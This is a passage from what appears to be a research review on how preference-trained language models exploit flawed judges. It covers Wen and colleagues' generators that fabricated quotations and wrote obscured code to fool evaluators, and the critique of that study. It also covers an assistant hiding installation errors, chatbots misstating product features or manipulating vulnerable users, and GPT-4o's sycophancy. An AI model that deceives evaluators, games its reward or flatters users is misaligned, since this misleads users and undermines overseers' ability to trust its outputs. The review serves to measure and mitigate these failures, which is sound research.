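Correctness hardly changed in any setting. The last column covers only questions that both generators got wrong, so differences in which questions they failed cannot explain the rise in the false-positive rate. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

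The table also shows where the extra approval went. An approved wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while an approved correct output raises approval and lowers errors. If correctness stays the same, then

rise in approved wrong outputs = ½ × (rise in approval + rise in wrong verdicts),

with each term measured as a share of all outputs. For programming, this is ½ × (14.3 + 14.4), or about 14 points, which is the whole increase in approval. With the general reward, it is 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the task-specific reward, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approved correct answers fell by 4.8. Plausible explanations made the model judges in the study by Cai and colleagues more lenient toward right and wrong answers alike. Here, people approved more wrong outputs but hardly any more correct ones, so they had become worse at telling them apart.

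The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three settings, so a few gullible evaluators cannot explain the result. Laziness cannot explain it either, since evaluators used the full three minutes on story questions from both generators and spent slightly longer on the trained generator's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

When Wen and colleagues also trained generators with ground truth as the reward, correctness improved and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

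### How the trained generators persuaded people

Both the untrained and the trained generators invented evidence, but the trained ones did it better. On a question about open-access journals, the trained generator supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. The evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The untrained generator sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its errors about cause and effect were subtler.

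In programming, a wrong program from the untrained generator typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the trained generator could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. In one case, the trained generator's program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests and the untrained generator's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught only the untrained generator's error.

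The trained generator's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on their tests. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the problem from the generator's internal activations. They adapted a method that had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs. On their own generator, it did little better than guessing. This fits the view that a generator can learn to mislead people without any concept of deception, but one detector's failure is weak evidence that there was nothing to detect.

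### What the generator and the reward model could see

In December 2025, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reported serious problems in the study's code. During training, the generator received only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. The three researchers had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86–89% lacked enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the generator's argument, without any of the story.

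The generator therefore usually had no way to know the right answer, and the reward model had no way to check it. A table in the original paper's appendix lists training inputs without the story, but the paper does not discuss the omission and describes its training as standard. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, each trained generator gave the same option, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. With two options, that produces an accuracy of about 50%. The original result was striking because accuracy did not improve, but this was largely due to the setup. The setup may not be the whole explanation, because accuracy did improve when the reward was ground truth.

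The programming experiment had milder versions of the same problem. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

They then corrected the story experiment that used the general reward. They gave the full story to both the generator and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts. They also had the generator reason before choosing an answer and gave the reward model more detailed instructions. In an ablation, they kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the full stories.

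| Run | Story text | Model and prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, rerun | Cut for the generator, missing for the reward model | Original | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly |
| Repaired | Complete for both | New | Reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |
| Ablation | Cut for the generator, missing for the reward model | New | Accuracy stayed near chance, without the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy |

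The difference between the last two runs shows that most of the gain in accuracy came from the full text. But the missing text alone did not cause the original pattern, because it disappeared in the ablation too. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have removed the pattern, and Chandna and colleagues did not test these separately. They conclude that the original result is fragile because it depended on an older model or details of the prompts.

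However, they count a result as exploitation only if reward rises while accuracy falls. The original claim was that people approved more wrong answers while accuracy stayed about the same. If a generator's arguments became more convincing while its accuracy stayed at chance, the result would support that claim but wouldn't meet their criterion.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward or the programming training. The repaired generator still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured how often people would approve those answers. Each run took eight large processors about three days, so the researchers could do only a few.

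### How much of the result survives

Wen and colleagues defended their setup in a reply that accompanies the re-examination. They argue that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts even if the leading laboratories can. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also maintain that the deception of human evaluators was unintended because, although they made the reward flawed on purpose, they never instructed the generator to mislead people or rewarded it for doing so.

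The argument about limited information is only partly convincing. People judge texts that they haven't fully read, but a person with three minutes can search the story for a quotation, and the reward model could not. Wen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which judges also lacked the full story, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. Most developers would also try to fix a pipeline in which the generator could not see what it was asked about.

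Even so, nobody has disputed the human verdicts. Training against a reward model that never saw the story produced arguments that fooled people who could read it. Arguments that persuade a poorly informed judge can therefore also persuade a better informed one. The story experiments are reasonable evidence about what happens when a generator cannot find the right answer and its judge cannot check it. The same situation arises in ordinary training whenever a question is too hard for both. But the experiments are poor evidence that preference training usually makes models more misleading, and the effect may be much smaller in a well-built pipeline.

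The programming result is more robust, since most problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running the program. But the study had ten evaluators, and the reward was based on two simple tests rather than a model of human preferences. The result shows that a generator can learn to pass the kind of check that people make, and that people then approve more faulty programs.

### When people see only part of what happened

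People who judge an AI assistant often see less than the assistant does. If it searches the web or runs commands, the user may see only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes training in this situation. In its model, a person sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the assistant according to the value they expect. Training on enough of these ratings maximizes how good the assistant's behavior appears, which may differ from how good it is.

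For any course of events, the overestimation error is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the reverse. Averaging over everything the assistant does gives

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation.

If no assistant is both truly best and apparently best, moving from the truly best to the apparently best raises apparent value and lowers true value. The difference between apparent and true value therefore increases, so overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both. Lang and colleagues call the combination of greater overestimation and higher apparent value "deceptive inflation", whether or not the assistant intends it. They call reducing underestimation at the expense of true value "overjustification". Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting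 explaining last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented values, that a successful installation is worth 10, doing nothing is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6. Installation succeeds half the time. An assistant that leaves errors visible is worth 2.5 on average and appears to be worth that much, while one that hides them is worth only 2.

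But after a hidden failure, the log contains nothing about the installation. If the user thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid an error and a 75% chance that it never tried, such a log appears to be worth 0.25 × (−6), or −1.5. The assistant that hides errors then appears to be worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1.5) = 4.25, so training favors hiding them. Training favors leaving errors visible only if the user thinks there is more than an 83% chance that such a log conceals a failure. In simulations of a similar example, Lang and colleagues found that the assistant's behavior switched exactly where the theory predicted.

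When each output is either correct or wrong and the person either approves or rejects it, average overestimation is the share of outputs that are wrong but approved, and the equation becomes the formula for the judge–truth gap. In the study by Wen and colleagues, both that share and approval rose in all three settings, which matches the definition of deceptive inflation.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and it assumes unlimited feedback. The problem disappears if people know exactly how the assistant tends to behave and reason perfectly about it. Modeling people's beliefs can help, but Lang and colleagues prove that it is not always enough. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so it is impossible to infer from ratings of the log how much the user objects to the suppression.

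### A shopping assistant that knew the answer

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a case where the generator usually had the information it needed. They trained chatbots to advise customers choosing among three products. The chatbot saw a table of prices and features, but the customer had to ask about them. During training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer and rated the service. It rated one chatbot right after the customer's decision, and the other only after learning something about how the purchase would turn out.

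In simulations of a shopping chatbot, training on immediate ratings steadily raised customers' satisfaction while their true utility fell below zero. Utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three products had 8K resolution when none did.

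Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people recruited online.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings given after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, although one gave much worse advice. That chatbot could see the product table, so missing information is unlikely to explain the bad advice, although some tables left a feature unspecified. The human study had no untrained chatbot for comparison, so only the simulations show that training on immediate ratings made the advice worse. The training ratings also came from a model rather than from people.

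*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a shopping task. After preference training, the share of responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply to more than 80%. The model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading.

Some of the persuasive effect comes from the format of the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used an AI that was right half the time and measured what share of the answers people judged correct were wrong. This share was very high when people read only arguments for the answer, and lowest when they read arguments for and against it. The study involved no preference training. The story experiments also used one-sided arguments, both before and after training, so the format cannot explain why people became easier to fool.

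### Feedback from ordinary users

Companies collect feedback from annotators paid to judge outputs and from ordinary users who choose to press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A company can give annotators instructions, time and tools, and stop using those who judge carelessly. Users have no duty to check answers and may rate one highly because it pleased them. Because of this difference, Chandna and colleagues doubt that the story experiments reveal much about training on annotators' judgments, though they accept that optimizing for user feedback has produced misleading behavior in real products.

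In the story experiments, the general reward model was trained on feedback from Chatbot Arena's users, and the task-specific one on feedback from evaluators who had no time limit and were told to do their best. The false-positive rate rose by about 24 points with each reward model. But neither model had access to the story, so the similar results are weak evidence about whether careful annotators are a safer source of feedback.

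Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer checking conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Because the users were simulated, the results show that such training can teach manipulation, but not how often real users reward it.

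Evidence from deployed products is less dramatic. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "Love Reactions" from its users. Messages that had earned them often ended with phrases like "bye, sending love!", so the chatbot learned to write "bye" more often. The share of responses containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when Love Reactions had a moderate weight in training, and to 2.8% when they had a large weight. With the large weight, the chatbot sometimes wrote the word repeatedly in a single response.

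*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports several related biases from another production system. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. They rarely gave one for a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer later, so a model trained to predict their reactions scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. The developers concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning and used them only as an extra score when ranking candidate responses.

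The best-known failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after users complained that the model had become too flattering. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and called the model's responses "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account, it disclosed that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions as a reward signal. The changes had weakened the influence of OpenAI's primary reward signal, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

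The episode shows that a deployed model can come to flatter people without its developer intending it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of user feedback, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thought the combination may have been responsible. In its explanations, OpenAI discussed flattery but gave no measurements of whether the model's factual answers became less accurate or its wrong answers more convincing.

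Before the launch, some of OpenAI's testers noticed that the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI released it anyway because users in a trial had responded well. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions that the update had added to training, so it was poorly suited to revealing that the model had learned to please users at the expense of honesty.

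## Measuring a judge on outputs optimized against it

To learn how reliable a judge remains under optimization, a developer has to check the optimized outputs with a method that the optimization cannot affect.

### The hidden check

In the self-grading experiments, Zhou compared each final answer with the official one. Neither the judge nor the generator had access to the official answers, the comparison never affected the reward, and the test problems were separate from the training problems.

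Evaluators draw new answers from the generator at each stage of training, record the judge's verdicts, and then look up which answers are correct. The counts give the acceptance rate, the generator's accuracy, and the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. The true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate measures the judge's discrimination. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate.

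The judge has to stay the same throughout, or a change in the numbers could come from the judge instead of the answers. A judge that gives scores also needs a fixed passing threshold, like the one Wang set before training. Resetting the threshold at each stage to hold the acceptance rate at, say, 50% would have hidden the rise in acceptance.

The test problems should stay the same too. Zhou took many measurements on a subset of 128 problems, where the untrained generator was right 30.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% on the full set of 1,319. A developer who switched from one set to the other between stages could see accuracy change by nearly 10 points even if the generator had not changed.

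A hidden check is unreliable if its answer key contains errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that automatically rewrite the instructions of models that review contracts and code. In one case, because of a data error, an agreement was labeled compliant in the answer key although it lacked required tax clauses. The model correctly reported the missing clauses, but its answer was scored as wrong, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the model's instructions.

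Answer keys can also leak. In early tests, one of Wahi's contract-review models could open files that contained the expected answers, and it scored 47 out of 47, compared with 68.1% without file access. One faulty test case exposed the leak because it required the model to report an ordinary period as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases, so a perfect score is a warning that the answers may have leaked.

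Even without a leak, a hidden check can become less reliable if a developer uses it too often. Someone who tries 50 training recipes and keeps the one with the best hidden score has partly selected for luck on those test problems. A check of final answers also misses bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

### The best-of-n stress test

Training a generator against every candidate judge takes a lot of compute. Best-of-n selection optimizes answers against a judge without training, and one pool of answers is enough to test many judges.

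Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems. The same model judged all 1,920 programs, and hidden unit tests established which were correct. Zhou then calculated what would happen on average if a user drew n of the 16 programs and kept one that the judge accepted. If the judge accepts A of the N programs for a problem, the chance that a draw of n includes at least one of them is

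1 − C(N − A, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Suppose the judge accepts 4 of the 16 programs, and only one of the 16 is correct, which is among those 4.

| Programs drawn (n) | Chosen program accepted | Chosen program correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 6% | 19 points |
| 4 | 73% | 18% | 55 points |
| 16 | 100% | 25% | 75 points |

In Zhou's experiment, the judge–truth gap grew from 0.20 at n = 1 to 0.588 at n = 16 (95% interval 0.506 to 0.669). The share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%, so nearly all of the increase in acceptance came from programs that failed them.

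Other judges then evaluated the same programs, some of them under two versions of the instructions.

| Judge | Gap at n = 16, strict instructions | Gap at n = 16, lenient instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.588 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.378 | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.522 | 0.637 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.106 | 0.722 |
| Ministral 3 8B | −0.094 | 0.155 |

A negative gap does not mean that a judge is safe. In a related test, Llama under the strict instructions accepted no wrong programs, but only 10% of the correct ones. The stress test results therefore need to include the true-positive rate along with the gap.

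The test can also miss errors that training would find. Choosing the best of 16 corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.8 nats, and the generator never changes, so the test reveals only errors that the generator already makes fairly often. A small gap is therefore weak evidence in a judge's favor, even though a large one is strong evidence against it.

Drawing more answers makes the test stricter. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, drew 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and had 14 public reward models choose among them. They fitted the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues to the reward model's own scores and to the true accuracy of the chosen answers, then computed

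degree of overoptimization = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true curve).

If the reward model's curve lies above the true curve throughout and has 50% more area under it, the measure is 0.5. This measure accounted for more than 70% of the variation in how well generators did after reinforcement learning against the same reward models. The stress test can therefore predict training results, at least in mathematics, but it took over 500,000 judgments per reward model.

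### Following the judge during training

A developer who tracks only the judge's accuracy during training can be misled, because that accuracy depends on how often the generator is right. With c for the share of correct answers,

judge's accuracy = c × (true-positive rate) + (1 − c) × (1 − false-positive rate).

The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is a better guide. If a is the acceptance rate,

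correlation = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × √(c(1 − c) / (a(1 − a))).

In the following invented example, the true-positive rate is always 95%.

| Stage | Correct answers | False-positive rate | Judge's accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 40% | 71% | 0.51 |
| Generator improves | 80% | 40% | 88% | 0.60 |
| Generator improves and its errors become more convincing | 80% | 60% | 84% | 0.43 |
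| Generator is almost always right | 98% | 40% | 94% | 0.32 |

In the third row, the judge's accuracy is 13 points higher than before training, although the judge now accepts 60% of wrong answers instead of 40%. The correlation falls, which reveals the problem. But it also falls in the last row, where the judge's error rates are the same as at the start, because few wrong answers are left to detect. The two error rates are therefore worth tracking separately. In Zhou's main experiment, the generator's accuracy hardly changed, so the correlation's fall from 0.28 to 0.09 (by this formula) is easier to interpret.

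A correlation across all questions can also make a judge look more useful than it is. If a judge gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.2 to every answer to a hard one, its scores correlate with correctness because more of the answers to easy questions are correct. But GRPO compares only answers to the same question, and this judge gives all of those the same score. The developer should calculate the correlation within each question and average the results.

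The judge's error rates become harder to measure if training damages the generator. When the generator was trained against Wang's weakest judge, its accuracy fell to 2% on 200 held-out problems, which leaves about four correct answers for estimating the judge's true-positive rate.

A rising false-positive rate is also an imprecise signal to stop training. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge's false-positive rate had risen 30% of the way toward 100% before the accuracy of the training samples peaked.

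### What benchmarks predict

Before any training, researchers usually evaluate a judge by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers in which the judge has to score the better ones higher. The 2024 study by Wen, Lou and colleagues found that this accuracy was only weakly related to the results of optimizing against the judge.

They also found that the best answers to include in a benchmark depend on the optimization method. A benchmark best predicted the results of best-of-n when it paired middling answers with poor ones, and the results of reinforcement learning when it paired good answers with middling ones. This is probably because stronger optimization produces better answers, so the judge has to distinguish between higher-quality answers.

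Kim and colleagues compared 16 benchmark designs by how well each predicted their measure of overoptimization. The last column shows the share of variation in that measure that each benchmark accounted for with one of their two generators.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before preference training | 3% |
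| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from GPT-4 before preference training | 18% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o solution | 21% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 94% |

The mathematics section of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, follows the first design. Its correct solutions are human-written and much shorter than the wrong ones, so a judge can do well by preferring short answers. In the last design, a judge gets credit only if all three correct solutions outscore all three wrong ones. This resembles best-of-n, where one overrated answer can cause a failure.

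The benchmark design that best predicted overoptimization was not the best at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. One design accounted for about 90% of the variation in overoptimization but 74% of the variation in training results, while another accounted for more than 83% of the variation in training results. Kim and colleagues therefore warn against tuning a benchmark to match their measure of overoptimization as closely as possible.

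Later benchmarks have not solved the problem. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *RewardBench 2* that better benchmark scores have not been matched by more useful reward models. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a benchmark to predict the outcome of a full training run. They call running the full training the gold standard, but prohibitively expensive.

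In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) then found two judges that scored almost equally on both benchmarks. Qwen3 14B scored 87.9 on RewardBench 2 and 65.2 on the human-preference part of the benchmark by Frick and colleagues. RRM-32B, a larger model trained specifically as a judge, scored 88.5 and 65.1. Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter generator against each judge. The reward rose in both runs, but the generator's average score on other tests kept improving with Qwen3 14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

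When the two judges chose the right answer on RewardBench 2, Qwen's explanation missed the real reason 20.1% of the time and RRM-32B's missed it 36.7% of the time. For example, a judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply but cite its bullet points as the reason. A generator trained against such a judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. This account is plausible, but it rests on comparing two judges that also differ in other ways. The measure may also favor judges that reason like Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons, checked the judges' explanations against them, and had a wrong-reason rate of only 1.7% itself.

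Benchmarks seem to predict the results of training better when their questions resemble those used in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the improvement from training, while accuracy on examples from the training set predicted that improvement much better. In simulated robotics, *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the robot's performance after training.

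### Predicting a particular failure

A developer can also try to predict which of a judge's errors a generator will exploit. One predictor is exposure, which is how often the generator writes a pattern and the judge accepts it. For the empty and manipulative answers that Lyu and colleagues planted, 97% of the time exposure ranked a pattern that was later exploited above one that was not. The false-positive rate alone did so 94% of the time, and the judge's static accuracy 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. The comparison is a little unfair to static accuracy, which is a single number and cannot distinguish between patterns in the same run. Measuring how often the generator wrote each pattern took 4,000 answers, about 5% of the number in one training run. The method covers only patterns that someone has thought to list.

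For fluent errors, which are harder to list, Zhou proposes a simple risk score:

risk = (false-positive rate before training) × (1 − generator's accuracy).

The score is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted. It was 0.51 for the generator in Zhou's main experiment and 0.31 for the generator in the programming test. The score is meant only to rank settings by risk.

Wang compared the risk score and ten other early measurements on eight pairings of generator and judge. The best one measured how steeply the chance of correctness rose with the judge's score. Its rank correlation with how deeply the generator exploited the judge was 0.95. Wang then fixed the prediction formulas before training against three new judges. Predictions from that measure had an average error of 0.188, about twice the 0.095 for predictions from the judge's initial discrimination. Three judges are too few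 to settle which measure is better, since random guessing would rank three judges perfectly one time in six. But a measure chosen because it fit eight cases is likely to do worse on new ones.

The same happens to judges. Wahi tuned a judge's instructions on 15 software directories until its quality ratings exactly matched the human ones 80% of the time. With the same instructions, the judge matched 51.9% of the ratings on the full set of 54 directories. If the full set included the original 15, the judge matched only about 41% of the rest. Some of the drop may come from the ratings, because a model calibrated to human judgments produced 39 of the 54. The tuning sample was also small. Even without tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

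### What zero errors in 380 answers means

In one of Zhou's experiments, a judge that solved each problem itself accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The true false-positive rate could still be above zero. A standard formula for the upper end of a 95% interval after no events in n independent trials is

upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84).

For n = 380, the limit is 1.0%. But the answers came from repeated tests on the same 128 problems, so they were not fully independent. If the judge always gave the same verdict on every wrong answer to a given problem, there would be at most 128 independent trials and the limit would be 2.9%.

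A judge that accepts fewer than 1% of wrong answers may still be exploitable. If it accepts one in 10,000, a test of 380 wrong answers has a 96% chance of finding no false acceptances. But a training run like those of Lyu and colleagues produces 76,800 answers. If most are wrong, the judge would probably accept several of them, and training would reinforce those. To lower the upper limit to one in 10,000, a developer would need to test the judge on about 38,000 independent wrong answers and find that it accepts none.

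The limit also applies only to the kind of answers in the sample. Further training, or a deliberate search for the judge's errors, can produce answers that ordinary sampling almost never would.

### Controls

Even accurate measurements do not show that the judge caused a change. The most important control is an otherwise identical run with rewards based on ground truth, as in the studies by Zhou and Wang.

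A study also needs several runs with different random seeds. Zhou's Gemma generator exploited its judge in three runs out of five, so a single run would have had about a 40% chance of showing no exploitation. Random variation can also look like progress. In one of Wang's pairings, accuracy rose by as much as 8.5 points in a single run, but never by more than 3 points on average.

If no run shows exploitation, the researcher needs evidence that the setup could have detected it. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted any answer that lacked the required box around its final result. The generator began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted answers.

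Samples can become more accurate merely because they have become less random, so gains in accuracy need a separate check, such as Wang's comparison of random samples with the generator's most probable wording. Wang found that samples also became less random early in training when the reward was ground truth, so an early rise in sample accuracy is not evidence of either new ability or judge exploitation.

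Finally, researchers have to check the software that reads the answers. If it misreads a correct answer as wrong and the judge accepts that answer, the study wrongly counts a false positive. Wang reviewed 300 accepted answers that the software had marked wrong and found that 17 were correct. Twelve of these came from one pairing, and correcting them removed an apparent difference in how much the two generators had exploited the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

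Missing answers can also distort results. In a test on competition mathematics, Zhou's software could not find a final answer in 32% of the outputs. The judge–truth gap for a single answer was 0.143 when unreadable and unfinished outputs were left out, and 0.090 when they were all counted as rejected. Reporting both figures shows that there is a gap either way.

Wahi describes a more dramatic failure, in which an optimizer replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder and the judge stopped giving ratings in the required format. The software silently entered a 3 out of 5 for every missing rating. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken judge as the best version.

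### Tasks without ground truth

All of these procedures require knowing which outputs are correct. Essays, advice and research plans usually have no answer key, so developers often use a stronger "gold" judge instead. But optimization can raise the gold judge's score along with the training judge's, as it did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Kim and colleagues had a milder problem when they extended their benchmark from mathematics to safety, where GPT-4o mini judged whether a model had refused a request. The relationship between benchmark scores and results became too unstable to be statistically significant.

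Careful human review is an alternative, but it is slow, and supporting a claim that errors are rarer than one in a thousand would take thousands of reviews. The reviewers may also share the judge's weaknesses. Wahi used model-generated ratings for most of the code benchmark because there would otherwise have been no benchmark.

A developer can instead test the judge on tasks with known answers and assume that the result carries over to other tasks. That assumption is hard to check, and a judge that withstands optimization in mathematics may still be fooled by essays. Planting known errors in otherwise good essays provides ground truth for essays, but it covers only errors that someone thought of, and optimization may find others.

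## Ensembles, penalties and retraining the judge

A developer who finds that a generator is exploiting its judge can try to fix the problem without changing the judge's task of scoring the answer it is given. The usual fixes are to combine several judges, lower the scores of answers the judges disagree about, stop training the generator early, and retrain the judge on answers that fooled it.

### Averages and pessimistic scores

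Suppose each of J judges scores an answer at its true quality plus an error. The errors all have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The error of the average score then has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

Averaging the scores of five judges cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single judge's if their errors are independent. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.5, five judges cut the variance only to 0.6 of its original value, and no number of judges can bring it below half. Averaging reduces the errors that judges make separately, but an error that raises every judge's score by 2 points also raises the average by 2.

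Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the 2022 experiment of Gao and colleagues with five reward models instead of one. The five shared their training data and pretrained starting point, and differed only in random seed. The researchers compared averaging with two pessimistic rules. One uses the lowest of the five scores, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

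score = average − λ × variance between the judges.

The table applies the three rules to invented scores, with λ = 0.5. The first answer deserves a 3 and the other two deserve a 2.

| Scores from three judges | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Averaging the judges' scores ranks the second answer above the first because one judge badly overrates the second. Both pessimistic rules correct this mistake, but none of the three rules catches the third answer, which every judge overrates.

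With best-of-n, the pessimistic rules worked very well. When Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement, the gold score eventually fell under averaging but not under either pessimistic rule, with n up to 12,500. Their final gold score was up to about 75% higher than a single reward model's. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced quality.

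Pessimism is also possible with one reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate the smallest change to the reward model's parameters that would flip an update from discouraging an answer to encouraging it, or the reverse. Their method guards against updates that a small change could flip, and it had better win rates than the alternatives in most of their tests. It offers less protection against answers that the reward model greatly overrates, because a small change would not flip those updates.

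### Errors that every judge shares

Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold judge. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and concluded more cautiously that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. They pretrained the same model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each version. The 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, but their scores differed on the answers that optimization produced, especially between models from different pretraining runs.

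This diversity made ensembles more useful. When reward models selected among summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the original generator 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five pretrained separately. A larger reward model scored these comparisons.

Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one reward model three scoring heads and used the lowest score. This performed about as well as three separate reward models. But the separate models all started from the same pretrained model, so the comparison doesn't show that extra heads can replace separate pretraining.

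Even the more diverse ensembles shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a generator to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data, lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, and training for factual accuracy produced short summaries that left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between reward models is a good sign of uncertainty in borderline cases, but that far from the training data they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

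A developer cannot use the judges' scores to detect errors that all the judges share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this by showing that if an answer's true quality were 2 points lower and every judge's error 2 points higher, the scores would be the same. Judges that agree may therefore all be wrong in the same way.

More elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores have not helped much. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems. At least one solution was correct for about 37% of the problems, but choosing by average score gave a correct one for only 10.0%. Using the best single judge gave 7.5%, and four more elaborate rules gave between 9.2% and 10.8%. None of these results differed from the plain average by a statistically clear amount. The generator was very weak, so the test could have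 missed a modest improvement.

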